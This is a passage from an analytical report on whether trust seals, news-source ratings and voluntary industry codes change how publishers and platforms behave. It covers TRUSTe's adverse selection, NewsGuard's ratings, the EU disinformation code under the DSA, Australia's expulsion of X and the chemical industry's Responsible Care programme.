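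These gains are probably larger than they would be on a real news site. The researchers acknowledge that the credentials were prominent. Participants also answered questions about where the pictures came from before they rated the outlet. On a real site, many readers would see only the logo, which had the smallest effect overall and none in the United States.

The results also cast doubt on the idea that labels reward good publishers. Outlets with a poor reputation, such as The Sun in Britain, gained slightly more trust from credentials than those with a good one. But a credential doesn't verify the article, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that people may trust C2PA more than they should. If any publisher can gain trust by signing its pictures, labels reward publishers for adopting the technology, whatever the quality of their reporting.

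In an earlier experiment, Feng and colleagues gave 595 social media users in the United States and Britain a feed that let them look up the origin of pictures and videos. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) found that this information often lowered trust and helped people doubt deceptive media. But Trattner and colleagues note that it also reduced trust in some credible content. The two experiments differ partly because Feng's feed included manipulated media, while the later one used only genuine news pictures with nothing suspicious in their records.

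### Effects that don't depend on readers

In the NewsGuard study, readers who had source ratings didn't send more traffic to reliable sites, so a publisher that improved its score would have gained little from these readers, at least over a few weeks. The ratings could still be useful because advertisers and platforms can also use them, and their decisions may matter far more to a publisher than those of individual readers.

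If 2 percent of a site's readers use a rating extension and a red shield makes them visit a fifth less often, the site loses 0.4 percent of its traffic, which its owner might not notice. The owner would certainly notice if an advertising company that supplies 30 percent of the site's income refused to work with badly rated sites, and that could happen even if no reader ever saw a shield.

The history of state-media labels suggests that such decisions can have strong effects. Twitter's labels seem to have had little effect on readers, but state outlets grew quickly once the company stopped restricting their reach. Facebook likewise used its classification of these outlets to block their advertisements. Both platforms could have acted on a private list without showing users anything, so these cases are better evidence for classifying sources than for labelling them.

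Publishers may also respond directly, by correcting errors or disclosing their owners to earn a better NewsGuard rating. An experiment that randomises readers can't measure that response, because when a publisher improves its site, the site improves for readers in the control group too.

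## Whether seals and ratings change the websites and publishers that carry them

Researchers have to examine a website itself to find out whether a seal or rating changes it. The most thorough studies of this kind concern privacy seals, badges that shops and other sites began to show on their registration and checkout pages in the late 1990s. Site owners paid a certifier for the badge as a sign to visitors that the site handled personal data properly. TRUSTe was the best-known certifier. Its main rival, BBBOnLine, belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organisations that handle complaints about businesses.

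### Privacy seals and the sites that bought them

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one. He published a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, in 2011. His safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software typed a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware.

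Edelman matched these results to the certifiers' member lists for about half a million of the most popular websites. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. The gap remained when he accounted for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also remained, though the estimate was smaller, when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

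Sites with BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better. Three of the 287, or 1 percent, were untrustworthy. This result is less certain because, if these sites were no better than average, we would expect about seven untrustworthy ones, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 percent of the time.

Both certifiers charged for the seal, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and up to $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so price doesn't explain the difference. But TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves, while BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. A site that sends its users excessive email has more to gain from a seal than a well-known company does, and TRUSTe's checks did little to keep such sites out. This is adverse selection, and it can make a seal a reason to trust a site less.

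Suppose there are 900 good sites and 100 bad ones. The bad sites need a seal more, so 30% of them apply for one, compared with 10% of the good sites.

| | Good sites | Bad sites | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Seal, if the certifier accepts everyone | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| No seal, if the certifier accepts everyone | 810 | 70 | 8% |
| Seal, if the certifier rejects 24 bad applicants | 90 | 6 | 6% |
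| No seal, if the certifier rejects 24 bad applicants | 810 | 94 | 10% |

If the certifier accepts everyone, a visitor who knows these numbers should trust a site less after seeing the seal. The certifier would have to reject 20 of the 30 bad applicants just to make the seal uninformative. In a 2006 reply to Edelman, TRUSTe said that 12 percent of its applicants failed to earn certification. If the certifier in the example rejected the same share of applicants, all of them bad, about 15 percent of the sites with a seal would still be bad.

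Edelman argues that TRUSTe's seal survived because users are slow to learn that it is unreliable. Once they learn, they should stop believing it, and sites should then stop paying for it. TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies that wanted to avoid regulation, and later members could profit from the reputation those companies had built. Old member lists fit this account. Of the sites TRUSTe listed in January 2000, 1.8 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of those it listed in January 2006. But Edelman had no safety data from 2000, so he assumed that sites had behaved then as they did when SiteAdvisor later tested them.

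TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what its software could do. So a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still keep every promise its seal covered. Edelman answered that users take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general, regardless of what it certifies.

TRUSTe also stated that every site it certified had to change something first. Edelman's figures can't refute this, because he didn't observe sites before they joined. If 8 percent of TRUSTe's members would have been untrustworthy without the seal, the programme improved its membership as a group but still left it worse than other sites.

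There is less reason to think that TRUSTe changed sites after certifying them. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change its practices as a result. He also cites a count of only two certificates revoked in ten years. Public exposure seems to have worked better. After Edelman named four untrustworthy members, TRUSTe replied that two were no longer in the programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. A TRUSTe employee added in a comment that companies had left because Edelman pointed them out.

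### The rechecks TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe itself had promised to recheck every certified site each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these rechecks between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company.

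TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). It paid $200,000, and the FTC's final order (2015) required it to report in more detail on its certification of children's services. In a statement quoted in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said that the missed rechecks were less than 10 percent of those due and involved clients with multiyear contracts. Most of these clients had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year.

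Even by its own account, TRUSTe had an untrue statement on its website for about seven years. It paid less than $200 per missed recheck, probably not much more than it saved by skipping them. The case doesn't show whether the sites TRUSTe skipped treated personal data worse than the sites it rechecked.

### Certified apps for children

TRUSTe was also one of seven organisations the FTC had approved to certify services under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires apps to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal data. Certified companies face more lenient enforcement, so the scheme is a form of co-regulation with a valuable reward.

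In *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, the legal scholar Rubinstein argued that the arrangement's design, including its oversight and transparency, answered virtually all the standard criticisms of self-regulation. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes and colleagues (2018) tested 5,855 free Android apps for children. They ran each app for about ten minutes with software that pressed buttons at random, and recorded what data it sent out.

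Most certifiers didn't publish a list of the apps they had approved, so Reyes and colleagues searched the web for seals and for privacy policies that mentioned them, and found 237 certified apps. Of these, 24 (10.1 percent) sent location or contact details without consent, about double the 4.8 percent in the full set of apps studied. A third of the certified apps also sent identifiers to advertising or analytics companies whose terms ban the use of their services in children's apps.

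TRUSTe accounts for much of the difference. Ten of its 24 apps sent location or contact details without consent. Among apps from the other six certifiers, 14 of 213 did, or 6.6 percent, and the gap between that and 4.8 percent could easily be chance. Two certifiers, the Children's Advertising Review Unit and the Entertainment Software Rating Board, had only two such apps among their combined 109. As with the privacy seals, results seem to depend on the certifier. But TRUSTe's 24 apps came from just seven companies, so one careless developer could account for several of the ten.

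Reyes and colleagues warn that some of the apps may have qualified for legal exemptions that the researchers couldn't detect. Their software also rarely got past login screens and parental controls, so it probably missed some violations. Like Edelman, they compared certified and uncertified products at one point in time. Certification may have improved some apps, but certified apps as a group didn't meet a higher standard than the rest.

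### What publishers changed for NewsGuard

NewsGuard has direct evidence of change, because its journalists contact publishers whose sites fail a criterion and explain how to fix the problem. NewsGuard announced in *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022) that 2,141 of the 8,414 sites it had rated since 2018, or 25.4 percent, had raised their scores after such contact.

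Some of its examples are changes to the journalism itself. A French health site added notes to its homeopathy stories saying that the science behind the treatments was unproven, and a well-known American site began publishing corrections more consistently. In many of the other examples, sites only disclosed information. Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, reached 100 points after it stated its liberal outlook on its website. A large American newspaper chain added ownership details to most of its sites, so one decision at head office may account for many of the 2,141.

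NewsGuard's points system gives sites a reason to disclose information about themselves. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), a site earns 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly. It earns 7.5 for disclosing its owners and financing, and more for labelling advertisements and naming its editors and writers. These disclosures together are worth 25 points. In 2022 a site needed 60 points for a green rating, so a site with 35 points from the other criteria could have earned one without changing its articles. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria could also have reached exactly 60 by meeting all the others, though in practice such a site would probably fail more.

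Steven Brill, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, said these publishers had "gamed" the system and called this "a feature, not a bug". He has a point, since readers benefit from knowing who owns a site even if the owner disclosed it only to raise the site's score. Nieman Lab was less impressed by an earlier count of 500 improved sites, saying they had "tweaked their online presence with some extra info".

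NewsGuard counted the improvements itself, and it sells the ratings. It also didn't compare these sites with ones it hadn't contacted, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. For small changes, though, the timing is fairly persuasive. When a publisher adds an ownership page soon after a journalist calls to ask for one, the call is the most likely reason. It is harder to tell why a newsroom began to correct more of its errors.

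A site's score can also rise without the site changing. NewsGuard reversed its verdict on the Daily Mail's website after discussions with a senior executive there, and admitted that it had been wrong about the paper's headlines.

The number of improved sites has grown slowly since 2022. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026), which it filed as a signatory to the EU code, gives a total of "more than 2,230", only about 90 more than in October 2022. NewsGuard may not have kept the count up to date, or most publishers willing to make easy changes may have done so when NewsGuard first contacted them.

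No independent study appears to have tested whether NewsGuard's ratings change publishers. The closest, *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025), found that ratings had stayed fairly stable since 2022. The team's conference slides, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), describe changes in individual scores as rare. That suggests publishers seldom keep improving after their first rating. But some sites make changes before NewsGuard publishes their first rating, and the database wouldn't record those as a rise in score.

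NewsGuard started rating Austrian sites in August 2022, which makes a proper test of its ratings possible. Web archives hold earlier copies of many news sites, so researchers could check whether Austrian publishers began to disclose their owners and correct errors faster than publishers in a similar country where NewsGuard wasn't active.

### What the Journalism Trust Initiative counts

Most outlets that take part in the Journalism Trust Initiative have not been audited. At one point, the initiative counted 2,000 outlets that had begun its self-assessment, which covers 130 criteria, 600 that had published their answers and 100 that had been audited and certified. A later count put participation at more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries.

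Only one in 20 of the outlets that had started the certification process held a certificate. Some of the rest may still have been working towards one, while others may have found the audit too expensive or learned from the questions that they would fail. If weak outlets drop out because they expect to fail, certified outlets will be better than average even if the process changes none of them. Many certified outlets were already well established. InPublishing lists RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, and CBC/Radio-Canada among the pioneers.

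The Journalism Trust Initiative says that it helps news organisations improve their internal processes, and cites interviews and testimonials from certified outlets on its website as evidence. These outlets may well be right about what they changed, but outlets that gained nothing are unlikely to appear there. When Swissinfo, a Swiss public service outlet, announced its second certificate, it also reported a quality score of 7.8 from a University of Zurich study, but a single score can't show whether certification raised it.

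There seems to be no independent study of the Initiative's effect on outlets either. CIMA, a media development centre in Washington, reviewed such labels and concluded that their effect on news organisations' finances was still an open question. Outlets identify gaps between the standard and their own practices when they first answer the Initiative's questions. If the Initiative kept those answers, it could investigate its effect on outlets' practices by comparing them with the results of later audits.

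### Who pays, and what publishers stand to gain

Edelman noted in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier that charges the sites it certifies earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. But TRUSTe and BBBOnLine both charged the sites they certified, and their results differed. Because BBBOnLine was stricter, it had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

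The Journalism Trust Initiative keeps setting the standard separate from auditing, which an accredited outside firm does. The outlet still requests its own audit, so the firm may not want to lose the outlet as a client. Publishing the outlet's answers offers some protection, because competitors and former employees can point out false ones.

NewsGuard takes no fees from the sites it rates. It earns money from readers who subscribe and from platforms, advertisers, AI companies, government bodies and others that license its data. These customers want to avoid embarrassment, which gives NewsGuard a reason to be strict. They may care less about sites that are rated too harshly. An advertiser that wrongly avoids a decent local news site can easily buy space elsewhere, but the site loses income.

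Advertisers and platforms give publishers their main reason to seek a better score, since Aslett and colleagues found no average change in what readers chose to read. NewsGuard says better ratings have in some cases led advertisers to place ads on a site. *Academic Researchers Make the Case that Search Engines Should Include Trust Indicators* (Kane and McCoole, 2024), a NewsGuard publication, stated that Microsoft's Bing used NewsGuard's ratings as one factor in ranking news.

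According to Pew Research Center, NewsGuard is launching a chatbot that draws only on sources the company rates as reliable and shares revenue with them. This will give publishers a more direct reason to improve, but it will also give NewsGuard a reason to keep rating popular publishers as reliable, because the chatbot needs their articles.

### The dispute over NewsGuard's neutrality

American conservatives argue that NewsGuard's ratings, which can cost publishers money, are unfair. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, describes NewsGuard in *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* as "known for targeting conservative outlets", including The Daily Wire itself. Others accuse NewsGuard of censorship because they believe a low score cuts off advertising to outlets whose politics the raters dislike. Right-leaning sources do score lower on average, and the two most heavily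 weighted criteria require judgment that outsiders can't fully check. Lühring and colleagues regard the database as the most comprehensive of its kind, but write in their slides that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nine criteria to every site, asks publishers for comment before marking them down, and has given good and bad ratings to sites of all political leanings. Lühring and colleagues also think an inherent bias is unlikely. In Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025), they attribute the gap to many small right-wing American sites that lack basic editorial practices. They checked by hand for sites missing from the database and found no political pattern. Another team had earlier found that NewsGuard's ratings agree with those of other assessors.

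This evidence is stronger on which sites NewsGuard rates than on how it scores them. Different assessors can agree because they share a bias. A better test would be to have people of varied politics score articles with the outlet's name removed. Bias is least likely in the disclosure criteria, since a site either names its owner or doesn't, but these are also the criteria publishers can meet without improving their reporting.

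The FTC, under its chair Andrew Ferguson, ordered NewsGuard to hand over extensive records on its ratings, methods and communications, including the identities of the entities it has rated since 2018, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. In January 2026 NewsGuard petitioned against the order. It argued that the investigation was retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, though it said it had cooperated with parts of the demand. NewsGuard had sued the agency by the time Techdirt published *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which sides with NewsGuard and traces the FTC's action to complaints from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster.

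The case has since reached a federal appeals court in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered from the investigation and from an FTC settlement over a merger in the advertising industry.

Political pressure can weaken a rating even if the rater wins in court, because customers may decide that using it isn't worth the trouble. The Daily Wire reported that Microsoft publicly distanced itself from NewsGuard in February 2025 and later removed promotion of the company from its website. If enough advertisers and platforms do the same, publishers will have little reason to care about their scores.

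## Before and after: what companies did when codes gained legal force or members left

A bad rating matters less to publishers if advertisers stop acting on it. The EU code on disinformation changed in the opposite direction in 2025, when it became riskier for platforms to break promises they had already made. This change is useful evidence because the same companies faced nearly the same promises before and after it. Signatories and outsiders may be different kinds of company from the start, and comparing Microsoft in 2022 with Microsoft in 2025 avoids that problem. But anything else that changed in those years, including the government in Washington, could also explain a difference in behavior.

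### A higher price for the same promises

Converting the code barely changed its text but made the largest platforms subject to yearly audits. A platform that receives a negative finding has a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations and tell the European Commission what it has done, according to *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research and advocacy group. The group has been a signatory of the code since 2023.

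Because the code is now also a benchmark under the DSA, declining one of its measures without explanation can count against a platform. Democracy Reporting International reads the law as requiring the platform to show that its alternative works at least as well.

A company that breaches the DSA can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is up to €6 billion. Breaking the code is not itself a breach of the DSA, so it can lead to a fine only if the Commission treats it as evidence that the company failed its legal duty.

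The 2022 preamble already stated the aim of turning the code into a code of conduct under the DSA, so companies knew when they signed up to long lists of measures that the code might gain legal force. They revised those lists shortly before it did. The Commission published the new subscription documents on 22 January 2025, more than five months before the audits began to apply, so comparing June with July 2025 would miss the main reaction.

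### What the platforms dropped

Democracy Reporting International compared the old and new documents for 11 services. The average number of measures per service fell 31 percent, from 76.8 to 52.8 out of 132. That total includes four commitments that have no measures of their own, each counted as one measure.

Microsoft's three services, Bing, LinkedIn and Microsoft Advertising, each dropped more than half of its subscriptions. Microsoft's total across its services fell from 223 to 101, TikTok's from 114 to 72, Google's from 216 to 155 and Meta's from 292 to 253. Microsoft accounts for 46 percent of all the subscriptions the platforms dropped.

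The overall drop of 31 percent understates the change because it includes administrative measures for running the code, such as maintaining the Transparency Centre and attending the Task-force. The average service kept 28 of its 32 administrative measures. In the six areas that deal with disinformation itself, the average fell from 44.5 measures to 24.8, a cut of 44 percent. More than half of the measures that remained in 2025 were administrative.

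However, a simple count gives every measure equal weight. Dropping a promise to hold a meeting counts as much as dropping a promise to label false posts, and Messenger counts as much as Facebook.

### The reasons they gave

LinkedIn gave the most direct evidence that the audits mattered when it withdrew from commitments on media literacy and safe design. It cited "auditing challenges" and argued that terms such as "critical thinking" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International responds that the code's reporting items are more specific than the DSA's general duties, which auditors examine anyway. That is true of many items, but LinkedIn's objection is reasonable for some. A company can tolerate a vague commitment when it assesses its own compliance, but may be less comfortable with one that an outside auditor interprets.

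LinkedIn's argument that fact-checking was out of proportion to the platform's risks was weaker, because in its 2024 risk assessment it had rated election misinformation and related risks as likely, critical and "high" overall. It also listed work with external fact-checkers among the ways it reduced those risks.

LinkedIn also withdrew from the commitment to help users check where content comes from, because it believed it would have to develop new technology to do so. Democracy Reporting International points out that the code lists C2PA as an example of a suitable existing tool.

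Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they don't allow such ads. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop taking political ads in the EU before a new regulation on them came into force, because it considered the regulation's definitions too broad to apply reliably. But Democracy Reporting International found that political actors had got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

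TikTok agreed to keep cooperating with fact-checkers and giving them information only if other signatories with similar services did the same. Such a condition can lead both sides to show restraint, as in the AI race modelled by Han and colleagues, but it can also allow one company's withdrawal to lead to another's. Meta had kept most of its fact-checking measures but reserved the right to reconsider them, so if it withdrew, TikTok could too.

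### Badly reported areas and deep cuts

If the companies were dropping promises they had not been keeping, they should have cut most deeply where their record was worst. No one has a full record of what they did, but Mündges and Park graded the early 2023 reports by subject, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| Area | Reporting grade, 2023 | Average measures per service, 2022 | Same, 2025 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
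| Help for researchers | 1.6 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Help for fact-checkers | 1.7 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 64% |
| Advertising next to disinformation | 1.9 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 38% |
| Help for users | 1.9 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 11% |
| Political advertising | 2.2 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 55% |

The two areas with the lowest grades lost more than half of their measures, and the three in the middle lost less. Political advertising was an exception, with the best grade but the second-largest share of measures lost. A plausible reason is that Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of these measures by 2023, so the high grade mainly reflects Google and Meta, which still sold political ads. Google then decided to stop selling them.

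Six areas are too few for a statistical claim. The correlation between grade and cut is close to zero across all six (about −0.2), but about −0.8 without political advertising. Because the result depends so heavily on one area, it can suggest an explanation but not confirm it.

The row on manipulation is also awkward, because the companies dropped only a tenth of their promises there even though their figures were missing, incomplete or unreliable for 94 percent of the relevant measures, the worst rate of any area. They have their own reasons to remove fake accounts, so keeping these promises may have taken little extra effort, even though they reported on them badly.

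Laws can also make a promise redundant. All the platforms withdrew from the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers and their projects. The DSA has its own system for giving vetted researchers access to data, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for it in July 2025. Political ads were also subject to a new regulation, so legislation was taking over some of what the code covered in two of the three areas where platforms cut the most. No legislation did this for fact-checking, the area that lost the most.

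### What happened to the practice behind the promises

The simple model of signing and acting predicts that a higher penalty will make companies withdraw promises without doing less. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 fit this prediction. YouTube gave up its fact-checking commitments, but it had never set up the programme they called for. LinkedIn left the commitment on the origin of content, but later labelled two thirds of the AI-made files in Indicator's March 2026 test. TikTok withdrew from the measure on using fact-checkers' work in its service but continued to run a fact-checking programme.

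Google Search is an exception, because it removed its fact-check box in the same year it left the commitments. Google may have planned to remove it anyway.

Science Feedback measured the share of false or misleading posts in spring 2025, before the code gained legal force, and again in October, after it had. X offers a rough comparison. The share rose on TikTok and YouTube (on YouTube from about 8.5 to 12 percent) and stayed broadly stable on Facebook, Instagram and X. The other platforms therefore showed no visible improvement over X in the first months after the code gained legal force.

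X looks worse on another of Science Feedback's measures, which compares the engagement per post of unreliable accounts with that of credible accounts of similar size. On X, unreliable accounts got about four times as much engagement in the spring and about ten times as much in October. On YouTube, the ratio rose from about 8.5 to 11. Both rounds of measurement took place after the January cuts, so neither measure can show what effect the cuts had.

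### The first reports and audits

Neither Meta nor TikTok had resumed the commitments it dropped when the first reports under the code's new status came out. Meta's March 2026 report follows its January 2025 subscription form, and TikTok's report marks measures it had declined that January. One of those measures would have given outside auditors access to check the accuracy of TikTok's reporting on disinformation and advertising money. Microsoft Advertising had also withdrawn from that measure.

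Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* points out that the Commission's notice announcing the reports described their contents but did not assess whether the platforms had done enough.

Auditors first examined the disinformation code in the 2025–26 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Audits began covering the separate code on illegal hate speech a year earlier. Of the seven large platforms that had signed it, five included results in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok left the commitments out, and X did not report on them individually.

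Audit results under the DSA as a whole look worse in the overall opinions than in the conclusions on individual duties. In the second cycle, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, which a single negative finding is enough to trigger. For individual duties, KPMG (2026) counted 79 percent positive conclusions, up from 72 percent the year before, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to progress. The better results may also mean that platforms have learned what auditors want to see, rather than that they have improved.

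Auditors can pass a platform on little evidence. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight social media platforms checked one duty, which is to let users declare paid content and to show that declaration to others. All eight platforms passed, but the only step every auditor took was to ask the company's staff how the system worked. Five checked whether the label was visible on the screen, and two checked whether it had been translated into EU languages. Only one auditor reported its sample size, which was one video.

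X passed its audit although it had no labelling tool and expected users to type a hashtag such as #ad. The auditor recommended adding a label, but X declined, citing the auditor's positive conclusion as a reason.

A negative audit conclusion does not force a company to change either. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and the site again refused to introduce age verification across its service. When they wrote on 1 December 2026, some platforms had not yet published that year's documents. These first audits of the disinformation code will at best provide a baseline, since there is no earlier round to compare them with.

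### What the Commission has enforced

The expected penalty also depends on whether the Commission acts, and it has shown that it will fine companies under the DSA. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its verification badge and for poor transparency about advertising, and later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its video feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). None of these cases was about promises made under the code.

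The case against Meta is closer to the code's subject. The Commission opened it in April 2024 over suspected failures to deal with deceptive advertisements, disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts. The preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 focus on scam advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Scams are illegal and have identifiable victims, so it is easier to make a case about them than about misleading vaccine posts.

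The EU has other ways to put pressure on platforms. In August 2026, a false rumour that the border of Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa, was open contributed to a deadly rush of tens of thousands of people. The EU then told Meta and TikTok to increase their monitoring and fact-checking (*EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). A direct demand during a crisis may influence platforms more than a measure they signed up to years before.

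The code itself has attracted less attention. EU DisinfoLab observed in July 2026 that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had not mentioned the code at its latest meeting. The board is still open to codes, however, and at its November meeting it discussed a possible new one on online scams and fraud (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

### Twitter leaves, and Australia expels X

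Twitter left the EU code in May 2023, under its new owner Elon Musk, but it had more or less abandoned its commitments months earlier, when it submitted a report that was close to empty. Its later conduct therefore can't simply be blamed on leaving.

X also remained subject to the DSA after it left. The Commission opened formal proceedings against it in December 2023, partly over its measures against information manipulation. The fine two years later covered other parts of that case. X has stayed in the hate-speech code, which auditors also check, so a general dislike of audited codes can't be the whole reason it left. Signing the hate-speech code may add less to X's obligations, because the DSA already requires platforms to deal with notices of illegal content.

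In Australia, an industry body expelled a member from a voluntary code that no such law backed. DIGI, an association of technology companies, launched the code on disinformation and misinformation in 2021 and later set up an independent committee to hear complaints. In 2023 the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia complained that X had removed the option for users to report political misinformation, shortly before a national referendum on an Indigenous advisory body. X did not cooperate with the committee, which found a serious breach and removed X as a signatory that November.

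The complaint succeeded partly because it was easy to check whether X had kept its promise to let users report such posts. But expulsion, the harshest sanction available, hurts only a company that values its membership. It freed X from commitments it was already ignoring and left DIGI with no further power over the company.

Australia's media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), assesses the code but cannot enforce it. In its 2021 assessment, ACMA criticised the code for covering only threats of harm that were both serious and imminent, and DIGI loosened that test the following year. In its 2023 assessment, ACMA still found that signatories published too little consistent data on Australia for anyone to track their performance over time. ACMA's criticism seems to have done more to improve the code's wording than the evidence that companies were following it.

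In November 2024 the Australian government abandoned a bill that would have let ACMA enforce such codes. If companies had been behaving well to prevent that law, their efforts should have weakened afterwards. Testing this would require grading how well they kept the same promises before and after that date.

### The change in American politics

The main rival explanation for the European cuts is political. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, and the Commission published the reduced subscriptions two days later. Science Feedback notes that observers often described the platforms' retreat as a response to American political pressure. The platforms also made their deepest cuts to fact-checking, the part of the code that American conservatives disliked most.

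This explanation fits poorly with how much each company cut. Meta had made the loudest political announcement, yet it cut the least in Europe and kept nearly all its fact-checking measures. Microsoft cut the most, and its advertising service also left commitments to provide enough staff for the code and to report on it every year, which no politician in Washington was campaigning against. Concern about audits or the cost of compliance explains those choices better.

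American political pressure and the DSA probably both led companies to sign fewer commitments. The pressure reduced the goodwill a company could gain by promising to fight disinformation, and the DSA made it riskier to promise and not act. Losing that goodwill can also lead a company to do less, so Google's removal of fact-checks from its search results is easier to explain by politics or a business decision than by fear of auditors.

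Meta's approach to fact-checking has differed by region. It ended professional fact-checking in the United States and, by September 2026, had begun to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Under that system, users write and rate corrections. In Europe, Meta remained signed up to the code's fact-checking measures. European rules may well have held it back, although this comparison can't separate the effect of the code from that of the DSA. Meta also kept its Latin American programme for more than a year and a half without a comparable code, so some of the difference may reflect the order in which it chose to make the change.

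### Pressure on lawful speech

Critics argue that the new arrangement is no longer voluntary in practice. Most false or misleading statements are legal, and a government that banned them would face challenges in court. But it can invite platforms to promise to act against them, treat that promise as a benchmark and expect reasons from platforms that decline, all while holding the power to impose very large fines. A cautious company will then restrict more than it has to. The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee made a similar argument against the DSA in July 2025.

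Democracy Reporting International replies that fact-checkers never had the power to delete posts or control recommendations, because the platforms made those decisions. This answers the claim that fact-checkers are censors, but not the worry about pressure on the platforms. The organization also argues that Europe has long limited free speech to protect other rights, citing Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. This argument concerns speech that is already illegal, so it doesn't address the objection, which is about legal speech.

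The code's measures differ in how much they restrict speech. Giving researchers data or publishing who paid for an advertisement restricts nobody's speech, and a fact-check label adds information to a post that stays up. The free-speech objection is strong when a measure reduces a lawful post's reach or cuts off its author's income. *Accountability in name only* recommends moving from voluntary commitments towards mandatory rules under the DSA, which would make this distinction more important.

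Four of the world's largest technology companies dropped almost a third of their subscriptions just before the audits began, which is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that the pressure to sign is irresistible. They might still be over-cautious about the ones they didn't drop. Researchers could test this by comparing how often platforms removed or demoted lawful posts before and after July 2025, in Europe and elsewhere. But they would need data on demotion, which fact-checkers working with the platforms say they don't receive.

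## Which design features predict compliance

The EU code on disinformation gained audits, a possible fine and a more attentive regulator at the same time, so researchers can't tell from its history which matters most. Codes about online information are also few and recent. Manufacturers have signed similar pledges for decades, and their behaviour is easier to study because American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals whether or not they join a voluntary scheme.

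### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

American chemical companies set up Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the industry's reputation. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The evidence therefore comes from companies with reputations to repair.

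Every member of the chemical industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's more than 100 management practices. These specified what a company should have in place but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement with a plan to use less office paper. Companies assessed themselves once a year. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so by the time the study appeared in 2000.

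King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally release. If the estimate was 100 units and the plant released 130, they counted it as dirty for its kind, even if plants in other branches of the industry released far more.

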